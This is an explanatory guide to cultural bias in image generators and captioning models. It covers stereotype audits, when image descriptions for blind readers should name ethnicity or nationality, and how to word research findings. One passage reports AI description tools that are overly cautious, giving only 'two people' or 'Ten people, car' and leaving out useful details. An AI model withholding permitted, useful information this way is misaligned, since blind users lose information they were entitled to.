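Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, combined 171 cultural identities with 14 prompt languages and seven image generators. A prompt might ask in Finnish for a photo of a German person, which would test whether the picture followed the identity or the language. A vision-language model described the pictures. The researchers then found the words that were unusually common for each language and generator, and checked which appeared in an existing list of visual stereotypes.

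For Chinese prompts to the image generator FLUX, these words covered 61.9% of the listed Chinese stereotypes, which doesn't mean that 61.9% of the pictures were stereotyped. The figure for Finnish was zero, because the list had only one visual stereotype for Finland, "sauna". Nearly half of the Turkish list was closely related words such as "angry", "fiery" and "violent", so one kind of picture could match several entries.

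When Holtermann and colleagues looked at all the common words instead of only the listed ones, Finnish no longer looked free of stereotypes. The generators often produced snowy forests, and one version of Stable Diffusion put trees in more than 68% of its pictures for Finnish prompts. The word "blood", which few people would have thought to list, appeared in the descriptions of about a quarter of another generator's pictures for Chinese prompts.

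Commercial image generators often rewrite a user's prompt before making an image. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied these rewrites without starting from a list. They wrote 280 prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room", and adapted each for 31 combinations of place and language. They sent all 8,960 prompts, including the originals, to three systems and compared the rewritten versions.

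Their first score, *markedness*, measures how far the rewritten prompt for a place differs in meaning from the one that names no place. The United States had the lowest scores, 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, and Finland, prompted in Finnish, had the highest, up to 0.47. A high score isn't necessarily bad, since a living room in Finland may well differ from the default.

The second score, *flattening*, looks for a small set of words that a system inserts whatever the topic:

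flattening = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

Prevalence is the share of the inserted vocabulary that is distinctive of the place. Spread is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. For the Swiss and Nordic contexts, prevalence was only 15% to 22%, but spread was 77% to 96%. Words such as "snow" and "chalet" appeared in prompts on almost every subject.

Urman and colleagues intend a high score to mean that prevalence and spread are both high, but averaging the two does not guarantee this. A place with 20% prevalence and 90% spread scores 0.55, the same as a place with 55% on both. The high scores for Switzerland and Finland come mostly from spread. Spread is more useful for checking captions because it directly measures how often the same few words recur.

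The researchers judged by eye whether the distinctive words were stereotypes. Egypt's included "pyramid" and "sphinx", and Mexico's included "sombrero" and "cactus". They also gave the original and rewritten prompts for four English-speaking contexts to two image generators that don't rewrite prompts. For Australia, "kangaroo" and "outback" were distinctive only with the rewritten prompts, so the rewriting had introduced them. For India, the generators produced some cultural markers, such as bindis, even from the original prompts.

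*Polytropos* also used an image service with a language model attached, and that model may have added some of the typical details in the reconstructions after the description was written but before the image was drawn.

Counting words, whether from a list or from the data, cannot show if they are accurate. "Snow" is a fair word for a photograph of Helsinki in January, and "pyramid" is hard to avoid when describing one of Giza. A filter that removed these words would give blind readers a less informative description.

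*Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion dressed people from many poorer countries in much the same clothes whatever they were doing, while it dressed Americans and Britons to suit the activity. Counting the word "sari" in descriptions would miss this pattern, because a sari at a wedding and a sari on a tennis court would count the same.

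### A small audit

One person with a few helpers can check a captioning model in about a week. The audit below assumes 40 photographs and uses the woman with the red umbrella as its example. In this version of the photograph, she has her back to the camera and wears a raincoat, and the sign on the shop beside her has the Japanese word for noodles.

An auditor can make one copy of each photograph with a single cultural cue changed, such as the sign being in Portuguese, and another with a neutral change for comparison, such as a blue bin instead of a green one. The caption should reflect the new sign, so the auditor looks for changes in how the caption describes everything else.

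*World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows why this check is worth doing. The researchers placed dishes from 30 countries beside other foods or against street scenes and landmarks from around the world, then asked ten models where each dish came from. On average, 15% of the answers switched to the added item's country, and another 12% to a different country on the same continent. Backgrounds had more effect than other foods. As a control, the researchers added an apple, a car, scissors or a teddy bear. These generally reduced accuracy no more than the cultural items did, and sometimes less.

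Only one cue should change at a time. In *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models*, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025) asked models for children's stories for 42 nationalities, using pictures they had also searched for by nationality. Either the prompt or the picture could therefore explain the differences between the stories. They also generated several stories from each prompt, which is worth copying. If captions of the unchanged photograph already vary between "woman" and "elegant woman", a similar difference after changing the cue is little evidence that the cue caused it.

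Evaluators can ask local people to describe the photographs, then compare their descriptions with the model's captions. The local people should write before they see the captions, so that the captions don't influence them. The comparison might show that the model always mentions a headscarf and never the laptop in front of the woman wearing it.

Two or more describers from different regions are better than one. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), the only Swiss German in a group evaluating generated images consistently marked down images that presented Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss. Participants from Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Uganda recognised the clothes in the images as part of their own cultures, but found them too heavily patterned and unlike what people wear now. Local people can also disagree about whether stereotypes are harmful. Ugandan evaluators thought stereotypes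 might damage tourism, while Swiss evaluators thought theirs helped attract tourists.

The local descriptions can also be used to test directly whether the model's captions contain enough detail to identify a particular scene. Participants read a caption and choose which of six photographs of similar scenes it describes. Guessing would be right one time in six. If people usually choose correctly from the local description but not from the model's, the model's description leaves out the details that distinguish the scene from similar ones.

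A reviewer can check a description by marking every cultural word in it. A word is *visible* if someone can point to the thing in the photograph, *inferred* if something visible supports it, and *added* if nothing does. For example, a reviewer could apply these labels to a model's description such as "A graceful woman in a kimono waits outside a traditional Japanese noodle shop."

| Word | Mark | Reason |
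|---|---|---|
| noodle shop | Visible | The word for noodles is on the sign. |
| Japanese | Inferred | The sign is in Japanese, though the shop could be in São Paulo. |
| traditional | Added | The building is plain concrete. |
| graceful | Added | The woman is standing still with her back to the camera. |
| kimono | Added, and false | She is wearing a raincoat. |

Most lists of cultural words would not include "graceful", but it belongs in the table if it appears only when the sign is in Japanese. An added word can also be true. If the model received a catalogue record or a location with the photograph, it helps to note which words came from that information. Whether a caption should state someone's nationality is a separate decision, even when the evidence is good.

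Two people should mark the captions independently, without knowing what the audit expects to find. If they disagree about whether something is visible, they can look at the photograph again together.

**Count photographs, not captions.** Five captions of one photograph are not five independent pieces of evidence. For each photograph, decide which version of the sign led to more added words across all its captions. Imagine that the Japanese sign did so for 14 photographs and the Portuguese sign for 3, with no difference for the other 23. If the sign made no difference, each of the 17 uneven cases would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, is:

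2 × (680 + 136 + 17 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁷ ≈ 0.013, or about 1 in 80

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get 14, 15, 16 and 17 heads in 17 tosses. The neutral change needs the same calculation. If changing the colour of the bin produces a similar split, the model's captions are sensitive to small edits in general, and the Japanese sign is not the explanation.

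## Deciding when a description should name a culture, nationality or ethnicity

In the audit, a reviewer would mark "Japanese" as inferred if the only evidence for it was a shop sign. Someone would still have to decide whether the caption should include the word. Suppose the woman with the umbrella turned round and a model called her "a Japanese woman". She might be Korean, or a Brazilian on holiday. Even a correct guess would single her out if the same model described a white woman on the same street as just "a woman".

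Leaving out a person's culture, nationality or ethnicity can also do harm. A blind person reading about landlords who turn away foreign tenants may need to know the nationality of the people in the photograph. And if captions never mention anyone's background, readers may assume that everyone pictured belongs to the majority.

### Uneven labels in human captions

People who wrote captions made both mistakes long before language models did. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) examines a dataset of over 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions by crowd workers. The workers often guessed at things the photographs didn't show, although the dataset's creators had assumed the descriptions contained only what was visible. They called dark-skinned people "African-American" whether or not the picture came from the United States, and called people who looked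 Asian "Chinese" or "Japanese". They also guessed at jobs, and two of the five workers who described a photograph of a man and a woman facing each other said he was her boss.

The writers also labelled some groups more than others. The clearest evidence comes from photographs of babies, which van Miltenburg sorted by hand:

| Babies | Photographs | Photographs with a racial or skin-colour label in at least one description | Share |
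|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Asian | 66 | 3 | 4.5% |
| Black | 36 | 4 | 11.1% |

The difference between 7 labelled photographs out of 102 and 5 out of 504 is unlikely to be due to chance, though the counts are too small for the exact percentages to mean much. Most of the Asian and Black babies had no label either, so the writers could describe a baby well without one.

The human-written captions for the COCO photographs have similar problems. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) found racial terms in them, including slurs. The caption writers also used different words for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, even after the researchers controlled for other visible differences between the photographs. One response is to treat ethnicity as something a picture cannot show. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022)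 lists it with mood and occupation among the attributes that cannot be inferred from an image. But banning ethnic terms would also remove labels that the describer knows are correct and that some readers want.

### What blind and low-vision people want

The details people want in an image description depend on where the picture appears. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people about images in different settings. According to Microsoft's *Alt text that informs*, people might want details of the place when a photograph of a person appears in a news story, but details of the person's appearance, including race, when the same photograph appears on a dating site. One participant wanted to know the race and gender of the board members pictured on an employer's website.

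The most detailed study of describing race is *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021), based on interviews with 25 people who use screen readers, software that reads a page aloud. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, 11 were transgender or non-binary, and three belonged to both groups. They could therefore speak both as readers of descriptions and as people whom others often describe wrongly. One Indian woman said other blind people regularly assumed she was white because of how she talked.

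Nineteen participants wanted to know what people looked like when the conversation was about identity. About half wanted this information to learn who appears in the media, and about half to work out whom they were talking to. One woman learned only later that a colleague was Black, and regretted missing the conversations they might have had about race and pay.

But participants rarely gave such information about themselves. Of the 22 who posted photographs at least once a month, only three regularly mentioned their own race, gender and disabilities, and even they did not do so every time. Most of the others thought their friends already knew what they looked like.

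Participants wanted describers to use the photographed person's own words when they could ask for them. If the describer could not confirm someone's identity, 24 of the 25 participants preferred concrete details, such as skin tone and hairstyle, to identity labels, such as race. Bennett and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of someone walking with a cane. The caption can begin "A Black, disabled, non-binary person", which is how the person prefers to be described. A stranger could write "a person with darker skin", and a friend could write "Leila".

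Concrete details have drawbacks too. One participant asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who has never seen colour. Others worried that "light" and "dark" encourage prejudice based on shades of skin. Two thought that sighted describers who make an assumption about someone's race should share it, so that the blind reader isn't the only one without it. But several feared that mentioning appearance in every caption would draw more attention to it than a sighted viewer would give it.

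The interviewees disagreed most about AI. Most were excited at first that it might tell them more about people's appearance, and one said, "I favor something rather than nothing." When asked to weigh this against the risk of bias, six still wanted AI descriptions of appearance released, nine wanted companies to fix the problems first, and ten doubted that AI should describe appearance at all. But 24 thought that people in photographs should be able to control how AI describes them or refuse to let it analyse them.

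The researchers recruited through activist networks, used American ideas of race and asked mainly about social media. Their results are a good guide to what can go wrong, but they don't show how most blind people in Jakarta or Warsaw would want a caption to treat nationality.

In newer studies, some users of current kinds of AI tools complain that they get too little information. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 users of Be My AI for *Beyond Visual Perception*. The app had described one participant's friend as East Asian. The participant already knew this but was glad to have access to such details. Others objected to the app's guesses about age and gender. One suggested "a woman with grey hair" instead of "an older woman". Bennett and colleagues found the same preference for visible details.

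In *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a study of 21 blind and low-vision people, a few participants found AI descriptions too cautious. One complained of captions that mentioned only "two people", with no names, skin tone or gender. The researchers suspect that companies' attempts to reduce bias cause this caution, though they did not test this.

Cultural information about things seems less controversial than cultural information about people. *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations* (Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 60 people with visual impairments, who rated cultural information in captions 4.1 for helpfulness and 3.9 for importance on a scale from 1 to 5. Respondents also tended to prefer short captions, so a cultural detail has to be useful enough to justify the extra words. When the researchers asked models for culture-aware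 captions, the models often added empty phrases such as "hinting at the drink's cultural origin".

### Where the rules conflict

Organisations that write *alt text*, the descriptions attached to images on web pages, have turned these preferences into different rules. Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, compared Facebook's automatic system with the guidelines of two museums, the Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York and the Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago:

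| | Skin tone | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | No public statement | Only when the system is especially confident, according to press coverage |
| Cooper Hewitt | "Light-skinned" or "dark-skinned" when clearly visible | "Black" or "white" where skin tone is obvious, and other terms where known and verified |
| Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago | The same two terms, when clearly visible | More definite terms where "obvious and known" |

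Facebook generally required its system to have about 80% confidence in a word before using it, and up to 98% for some sensitive words, whereas the museums ask whether anyone has verified that a label is correct. Hanley and colleagues separate doubts about a system's accuracy from doubts about the categories themselves and about whether a detail matters in context. A confidence threshold addresses only accuracy. A model might report 98% confidence that a face resembles those labelled "Chinese" in its training data, but the woman in the photograph could still be Malaysian.

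Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who advised both museums, argues that a describer can see skin colour but has to infer ethnicity. Cooper Hewitt allows "black" and "white" on the basis of skin tone, but both words also name social groups. A describer following this rule could call a dark-skinned man from Chennai "black" when he may not think of himself as Black. The Chicago museum avoids this mistake by requiring the label to be known as well as obvious.

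These rules reflect different views of which error is worse. Cooper Hewitt's general principle is that describers should share whatever they can see with people who cannot see it. Facebook worried that a blind user, unable to check a wrong tag, might repeat it and offend someone. This caution, along with technical limits, could make Facebook's descriptions almost useless. Its system described a photograph of President Kennedy's car in Dallas, taken shortly before his assassination, as "Ten people, car."

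Some of the difference comes from scale. The Chicago museum had about 2,500 works, and its staff could look up who was in a portrait. Facebook users uploaded 350 million images a day.

These rules date from 2021 or earlier, so they don't show what a company's models do now. The more recent rules of the Cleveland Museum of Art and Nasjonalmuseet limit descriptions to what is visible, which, read strictly, excludes guesses about ethnicity. But they don't settle whether "Black" describes something visible.

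For a current AI product, an evaluator should read the developer's usage policy and the model's *system card*, a document about its testing and limits, and then test the model. One simple test is to request descriptions of a portrait of someone whose nationality is on record, first without a caption and then with one that gives the nationality, repeating each request several times. If the model names a nationality without the caption and nothing else in the picture supports it, it is guessing from the person's appearance. If it leaves the nationality out even when the caption gives it and the reader has asked for it, the model is too cautious. Guessing is worth checking for because *Cultural awareness in vision-language models* tested which countries models associate with people from six racial groups and found persistent biases.

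### Four questions for the describer

The studies and rules suggest four questions, which apply to a person writing a caption as well as to a model's instructions.

1. **Does the label come from context or from someone's looks?** A catalogue record, an event programme or the person's own profile can support a label. A face cannot. Some tools already use context: *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024) presents a browser extension that draws on the web page around an image. But context needs care, because a stock photograph in an article about Indonesia may show someone from the Philippines.
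2. **Does the label matter to the image's purpose?** A person's ethnicity may be essential in a report on police stops and irrelevant in an advertisement for shoes. When a blind person photographs a banknote, its country is probably the main thing they need to know. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that human captions named American and Australian money but not Japanese money or notes from Arab countries.
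3. **Would the describer mention the same thing about someone from the majority?** If a caption gives the skin tone of one board member in a group photograph, it should give everyone's. Otherwise it should give nobody's.
4. **Can the describer name something visible more exactly?** "A woman in a sari" is more informative than "a woman in ethnic dress", and it makes no claim about her nationality. The same goes for scripts and dishes.

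A label for a person should pass the first three tests. The fourth question is useful even when the label fails them, because a precise word for a garment often conveys what the label would have suggested.

When a user asks a model where a stranger is from, the purpose of naming an origin is clear, but the person's face is still poor evidence of it. The model can describe what is visible and add that the photograph does not show where the person comes from. The two participants who wanted describers to share their assumptions might find this evasive, but a confident wrong answer is hard for a blind user to detect.

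### Three examples

A festival's website shows a dancer on stage, and the programme identifies the costume as that of *legong*, a Balinese dance. A good caption is "A dancer in Balinese legong costume and a gold headdress raises one arm and looks to the side." This is better than "A dancer in a colourful costume", which omits a fact that the festival has published and that many visitors came for. It also avoids the guess in "A Balinese woman in traditional dress", since the dancer could be a student from Amsterdam.

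The caption leaves out "traditional" because of the third question. For a ballet on the same website, the describer would probably mention the tutu without calling it traditional European dress. If the page were about the performers' lives and the programme gave the dancer's name and home town, the caption could include those too.

A street portrait with no title, location or photographer's note shows a woman laughing on a corner in front of a shop with a sign in Arabic letters. Describing her as "an Arab woman" relies on two guesses. The first is that the sign is in Arabic, though Persian and Urdu also use forms of the Arabic script. The second is that the sign indicates her ethnicity, when it indicates something about the shop, not about her.

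The describer could write "A woman with light-brown skin and grey hair laughs on a street corner. The shop sign behind her is in Arabic script." The skin tone belongs there only if the describer also mentions it for pale people in similar portraits. "Woman" is a judgement from appearance, and "person" would be preferable under the Chicago museum's guidelines unless her gender was evident and verifiable. If the portrait later appears in an exhibition about migration, the describer should ask the photographer how the woman describes herself instead of guessing from her face.

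A photograph shows stuffed vine leaves with yoghurt and a slice of lemon. Cooks make versions of this dish in Greece, Turkey, Armenia, Lebanon and elsewhere, under names that include *dolmades*, *sarma* and *tolma*. Calling it "Greek dolmades" would pick one country without evidence, but "green rolls on a plate" would be too vague to help someone decide whether to eat them. Karamolegkou and colleagues give a real example of such vagueness, in which Be My AI described *sambar*, a lentil and vegetable stew, as "a bowl of soup".

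"Stuffed vine leaves with yoghurt and lemon" is short, exact and fits the dish in all of these countries. If the photograph comes from an Armenian restaurant's menu, the caption should use the menu's name, *tolma*. If the describer isn't sure what the leaves are, one "probably" is enough. Facebook tried attaching a confidence level to every tag, but users found the levels cumbersome and hard to interpret. Someone about to eat the dish may find it more useful to be warned that the photograph doesn't show whether there is meat inside.

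## Wording the finding and reviewing it before publication

Researchers who report on captions, like the person describing the vine leaves, can write a sentence that is more definite than the evidence allows or so general that it hides a real difference. They can make either mistake even after a sound analysis, when they write the title, the conclusion and the press release.

### Five levels of claim

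The table gives one finding at five levels, from a set of outputs to the members of a culture. Only the first sentence reports a result, from the study by Sabir and colleagues. The others show how to word stronger claims if someone had the evidence for them.

| What the claim covers | How it would read | What it needs beyond the level above |
|---|---|---|
| 1. These outputs | A judge model labelled 28.64% of these Japanese descriptions and 19.80% of these English ones as opening with the background. | A count, and the rule for counting |
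| 2. This model, in this language, on these images | GPT-4o opened descriptions of these photographs with the background more often in Japanese than in English. | Several prompt wordings, repeated runs, and native speakers' labels in both languages |
| 3. Descriptions in the language | Image descriptions open with the background more often in Japanese than in English. | Captions by many people and several models, for several kinds of photograph |
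| 4. Speakers of the language | Japanese speakers are more likely than English speakers to begin with the background when they describe a photograph. | A varied sample of speakers, all describing the same photographs under the same instructions |
| 5. Members of a culture | People who grew up in Japan pay more attention to backgrounds than people who grew up in the United States. | A test that separates culture from language, and a measure of attention that doesn't depend on descriptions |

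To reach level 2, Sabir and colleagues would mainly need English speakers to label a sample of the English descriptions, since native speakers have checked only the Japanese ones. Repeated runs matter less here because chance variation mostly averages out over 5,000 photographs, but a different prompt could still shift all the descriptions in the same direction.

Berger and Ponti worried that too few people had written the Crossmodal captions, so they turned to the much larger COCO collection. This moved their finding from level 2 towards level 3, and it supports a claim about Japanese captions of such photographs. It doesn't quite reach level 4, because people who write captions for a dataset may differ from other speakers and may be following the project's instructions.

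No number of additional model captions can raise a study to level 4, because the difference between two languages can go one way in people and the opposite way in a model, as it did in Ye and colleagues' English and Japanese results. A study of people can start at level 4 without involving a model, as Senzaki and colleagues' experiments did. Even then, a result from students in Canada and Japan needs further samples before it applies to other speakers.

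Level 5 requires a different design. Researchers can test bilingual people in both languages, as Ji and colleagues did, or compare two countries that share a language. They also need to measure what people look at or remember, because a description shows only what someone chose to say.

### Rewriting an overstated result

The subtitle of Sabir and colleagues' paper is "Holistic Attention in Japanese Versus Analytical Focus in English". But the judge classified how descriptions opened, which does not measure attention. "Versus" suggests opposites, but most descriptions in both languages opened with the main object. A reader who sees only the title could also take "Japanese" to mean a people rather than a language.

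The American Psychological Association's *Journal Article Reporting Standards* (2020) recommend that a title identify the main variables and the populations studied. Here the descriptions came from models, so the title should name the models. The data support the title *How Image Descriptions by GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and VILA-JP Open in Japanese and English*. The title should not announce a difference until people have checked the English labels.

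The paper's conclusion is that model size and output language "influence how vision-language models inherit cognitive style or cultural awareness". A version at level 1 would be:

> GPT-4o described 5,000 COCO photographs in Japanese and English. A judge model labelled 28.64% of the Japanese descriptions and 19.80% of the English ones as opening with the background. Most descriptions in both languages opened with the main object. Changing the examples in the judge's prompt reduced the gap from 8.84 to 4.42 percentage points. Translating human captions between the two languages moved the scores by 13 points on average, so word order may explain the whole gap. The study did not test how speakers of either language look at photographs.

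This version leaves out model size because the models also differ in developer and training data. It is longer and less exciting than the original, but a reader could repeat any sentence from it without misleading anyone.

Other sentences in the paper need smaller changes:

| Change | Wording in the paper | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity instead of a generic | GPT-4o "tends to generate holistic Japanese descriptions" | Native speakers labelled 17.75% of a sample of GPT-4o's Japanese descriptions as holistic. |
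| Past tense and a named sample instead of a timeless statement about a region | East Asians "tend to adopt a holistic perspective" | In Masuda and Nisbett's experiment, Japanese students made at least 60% more remarks about the field than American students did. |
| A stated alternative instead of a single cause | Images from Japanese or East Asian settings "naturally elicit more holistic descriptions" | The judge labelled more descriptions holistic for the photographs from Japan, but the researchers had chosen those photographs by a different rule. |
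| The overlap as well as the averages | Examples in the two languages are "reflecting different cognitive styles" | In the main test, 71% of the Japanese descriptions and 80% of the English ones opened with the main object. |

Native speakers labeled 82% of GPT-4o's Japanese descriptions as analytic, so it is misleading to say that the model "tends to generate holistic" descriptions. That wording makes sense only as a comparison with VILA-JP, and the gap between the two models was within the margin of error. Stating the percentage also keeps readers from guessing it, and they often guess too high when they read a generic sentence.

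The past tense suits a finding because an experiment took place once, with particular people. The present tense can make its result sound like a permanent trait. The past tense also suits findings about models, because "GPT-4o opens descriptions with the background" may remain in print long after the developer has changed or withdrawn the version tested.

Calling the participants "Japanese students" rather than "East Asians" lets readers see who took part and who didn't, such as older Japanese people or anyone from Korea.

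A caption study that attributes a difference to culture should also state the alternative explanations. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) summarises earlier guidance for geneticists, which cautions that a lack of data on people's environments can lead researchers to attribute unexplained differences between populations to genes. Researchers who study captions without measuring the effects of grammar, instructions or the choice of photographs can likewise attribute those effects to culture.

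**Overlap.** Suppose someone draws one Japanese and one English description at random from the main test. The chance that both have the same label is:

0.2864 × 0.1980 + 0.7136 × 0.8020 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

The two averages alone would not tell most readers that a matching pair is more likely than a mismatched one.

### Rewriting an understated result

Berger and Ponti compared how many things writers mentioned when describing photographs from places where their language is spoken and photographs from elsewhere. They conclude that the number depends on the environment in the photograph "rather than its familiarity". This conclusion leaves out the four exceptions in their results, so a developer who read only the conclusion might assume that familiarity never matters.

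A better version would be:

> In most of the 31 languages, writers mentioned about as many things in photographs from home as in photographs from abroad. Writers in Filipino, Vietnamese, Japanese and Thai mentioned significantly more in photographs from home. The difference may come from familiarity, the contents of those photographs, or the habits of a few writers.

The contents of the photographs could plausibly explain the Japanese result, because writers in every language mentioned more in photographs from Japanese-speaking areas than in those from English-speaking areas. To test whether familiarity matters, researchers could compare how much Japanese writers and others mention in the same photographs. If it does, the Japanese writers' lead should be larger on Japanese photographs than on those from abroad.

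Claims that people are alike need the same care. Berger and Ponti write that languages "universally prefer" words of middling specificity, such as "chair" instead of "furniture" or "armchair". The pattern appeared in all 31 languages, but they measured specificity in English translations, and they acknowledge that a word with no English equivalent may become a more general one. A safer wording is "In English translations of captions from 31 languages, words of middling specificity were the most common".

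### Figures, flags and colours

The labels in a table can suggest that one group is normal and the other is a variation. In Sabir and colleagues' tables, "GPT4o" means the model writing in English and "GPT4o-JP" means the same model writing in Japanese. A university handout, *APA 7 Bias Free Language Guidelines* (2025), advises against making one group the standard and recommends parallel names. "GPT-4o, English prompt" and "GPT-4o, Japanese prompt" would follow that advice. They would also avoid "JP", which is the code for the country, while the code for the language is "ja".

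Berger and Ponti label their graphs with language codes, which is better than using flags because a flag represents a country. Spain's flag beside Spanish captions would leave out Mexico, and no single flag fits English. The codes still need a key, though, because "uk" on one of these graphs means Ukrainian, and many readers will think of the United Kingdom.

A chart's colours can lead readers to a conclusion before they have looked at the data. If a chart of 11 countries shows "Eastern" ones in red and "Western" ones in blue, readers will look for two clusters. Using the same colour for every country and sorting the countries by result lets readers see whether the clusters exist. If the study predicted a division by region, the researchers can mark it, as long as they also show the countries that don't fit.

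The chart's scale also affects how large the difference looks. A bar for 28.64% is about 1.4 times as tall as one for 19.80% if the axis starts at zero, but almost six times as tall if it starts at 18%.

Berger and Ponti's main graph shows the distribution and quartiles for each category of thing, so readers can see that the languages vary much more in how often captions mention the sky than in how often they mention jewellery. But each point in those distributions is the average for one language, so the graph doesn't show how much people who write in the same language differ. A claim about speakers would need that information.

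Example pictures deserve as much attention as graphs, because people remember them. Sabir and colleagues print two photographs for which GPT-4o's English description opens with the object and its Japanese one with the background. In the main test, at most 28.64% of the Japanese descriptions opened with the background, so no larger share of the photographs could have shown this contrast. Researchers can draw examples at random, or say that they chose them to show a contrast and print a common case beside them.

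### Press summaries

The University of the Philippines' summary of Lacko and colleagues' 11-country study avoids most of the usual faults. Its headline refers to "respondents" instead of nations. The text gives the number of countries and an approximate sample size, puts "Western" and "Eastern" in quotation marks, and qualifies one of its main statements with "at least for our data".

It could still be clearer about who took part. It refers to almost a thousand "people", when they were all university students. It also doesn't mention that the study didn't include Japan or the United States, so a reader might think the researchers had repeated the original comparison and found nothing. One more sentence would have prevented this: "The participants were university students, and Japan and the United States were not included."

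For the Japanese and English model study, "AI picture descriptions may open differently in Japanese, and grammar could be why" is a better headline than the tempting "AI sees the world like the Japanese", which makes a level 5 claim from level 1 evidence. The better headline includes the main limitation, which people who see only the headline would miss if it appeared in the sixth paragraph. Before approving a press release, the researchers can check which of the five levels its headline belongs to, since they know the evidence and the press officer may not.

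### What existing standards require

The most relevant standards are the American Psychological Association's *Journal Article Reporting Standards for Race, Ethnicity, and Culture* (JARS–REC). Palgrave describes them as one result of the association's 2021 apology to people of colour for its part in promoting racism. The working group that wrote them began work in May 2022, according to UW Psychology's *Priscilla Lui served on APA working group*, and meant them for reviewers and editors as well as authors.

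The University of Glasgow's *Teaching resources on Equality Diversity and Inclusion for Psychology* summarise the 2023 standards. Researchers should discuss race, ethnicity or culture only where relevant to the study. Those who study a particular group should belong to it or have consulted its members, and should consider whether psychological theories apply to people of colour. Wherever possible, participants should be able to describe their identity in their own words.

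The APA's guidance on bias-free language deals with individual words and phrases. For race and ethnicity, it recommends specific names, such as "Japanese American" instead of "Asian American", and advises against dividing people into "White" and "non-White". It also discourages phrases such as "the Black race", which present a group as if everyone in it were the same. IAMCR, an association of media researchers, has a copy of the race and ethnicity pages on its website.

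Regional names are less precise than they look. The same guidance gives Vietnam as an example of both a Southeast Asian and an East Asian country. A study that compares "East Asian" captions with others should therefore list the languages or countries it includes.

A more specific label is not always better supported. Changing "East Asian" to "Japanese" makes a sentence narrower, but if the only evidence is a model's answers to Japanese prompts, the study still has no Japanese participants. The APA wrote its guidance for research on people, so it doesn't cover this case. The label "Japanese-language descriptions" would match the evidence.

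Psychiatric Services' *Checklist for Reporting of Race/Racialization, Ethnicity, and Culture (REC) Data* is easier to adapt. It has 16 questions, mostly yes-or-no, and gives "Japanese", "Western" and "Spanish" as examples of terms that may need a definition. Two questions cover whether participants can read the language of a test and whether the test works adequately in every group. In many caption studies the test is a judge model, so the equivalent is reporting the judge's error rate in each language.

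The checklist's weakness is that most of its questions cover only whether a manuscript mentions something. A paper can define its terms and discuss its limitations but still reach a conclusion that ignores both. The journal later reduced the list to eight items (Psychiatric Services, *REC Checklist feedback*).

The genetics guidance that the National Academies summarise starts with whether a study needs group labels at all. If it does, researchers should explain why they chose those labels and how they assigned them. When they put new labels on old data, they should also explain how the new labels relate to the old ones. Anyone who groups Spanish captions with English ones as "Western", for example, should explain what makes them Western, because most Spanish speakers live in Latin America.

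Researchers don't always follow reporting standards. Boda, Fetter and colleagues (2024), in *A Scoping Review of Research Methods*, examined 50 studies that used data from one large American research project and found that their reporting did not match JARS–REC. *Addressing ethical challenges in the reporting of race and ethnicity population descriptors* surveyed 27 journals that publish human neuroscience and found that six gave authors no guidance on the subject and another four gave guidance only for clinical trials. Most of the guidelines didn't explain how to define the categories. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* therefore recommends separate guidelines for peer reviewers, who can check whether authors have followed the rules.

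AI researchers document a dataset in a *datasheet*, which describes how the dataset was made, who collected it, who labelled it and what it is suitable for. They document a model in a *model card*, which gives its version, intended uses and test results, preferably broken down by group. For a comparison of captions, these documents should include the number of writers in each language, where the researchers found them and what instructions they received. For captions by a model, they should include the exact model version, the date, the prompts and settings, and any examples the judge saw.

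Missing or mistaken details of this kind have already caused problems. The number of Crossmodal writers is uncertain, and Sabir and colleagues mistakenly believed that their Japanese captions were translations. A complete datasheet included with each collection would have made both problems less likely.

### What an ethics statement changes

In their closing ethics statement, Sabir and colleagues ask that portrayals of cultural cognitive styles be accurate, fair and free of reductive bias. But they also describe holistic and analytic thinking as differences "known to vary across cultures", particularly between Western and East Asian ones, which assumes that the styles exist. The statement doesn't seem to have influenced their analysis. They could, for example, have given the judge a third label for mixed descriptions, or had English speakers check its work.

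Berger and Ponti's statement is more specific: they write that cultures keep changing, and that their results are a "snapshot" rather than a record of permanent characteristics. This directly addresses the mistake of treating a tendency as fixed, but not that of treating a few writers as a culture, since a snapshot of a culture must still represent it. Their worry about the number of writers was more useful, because it led them to analyse a second, much larger collection.

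An ethics statement can be useful even if it doesn't change the analysis. It can warn readers against a particular use of the results and give critics a standard to hold the paper to. But it cannot make an unsupported conclusion acceptable, and people who quote the abstract may never see it. If the warning matters, it belongs in the sentence that states the result. "In captions collected for one project, Japanese writers mentioned shirts more often" needs less correction than "Japanese mentions clothing far more frequently" followed several pages later by a warning that cultures change.

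A simple check is to imagine the paper without its ethics statement. If the data, analysis and conclusion would all be the same, the authors should consider what the statement ought to have changed.

### A reviewer's checklist

Authors can use these questions before submitting a manuscript, and reviewers can use them when assessing it. If an answer is unsatisfactory, the manuscript needs different wording or more evidence, not another paragraph about limitations.

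1. What is the strongest claim in the title, abstract, conclusion or press release? Decide which of the five levels it belongs to, then find the evidence for that level. If the claim is about people and the evidence comes only from models, the claim has to change.
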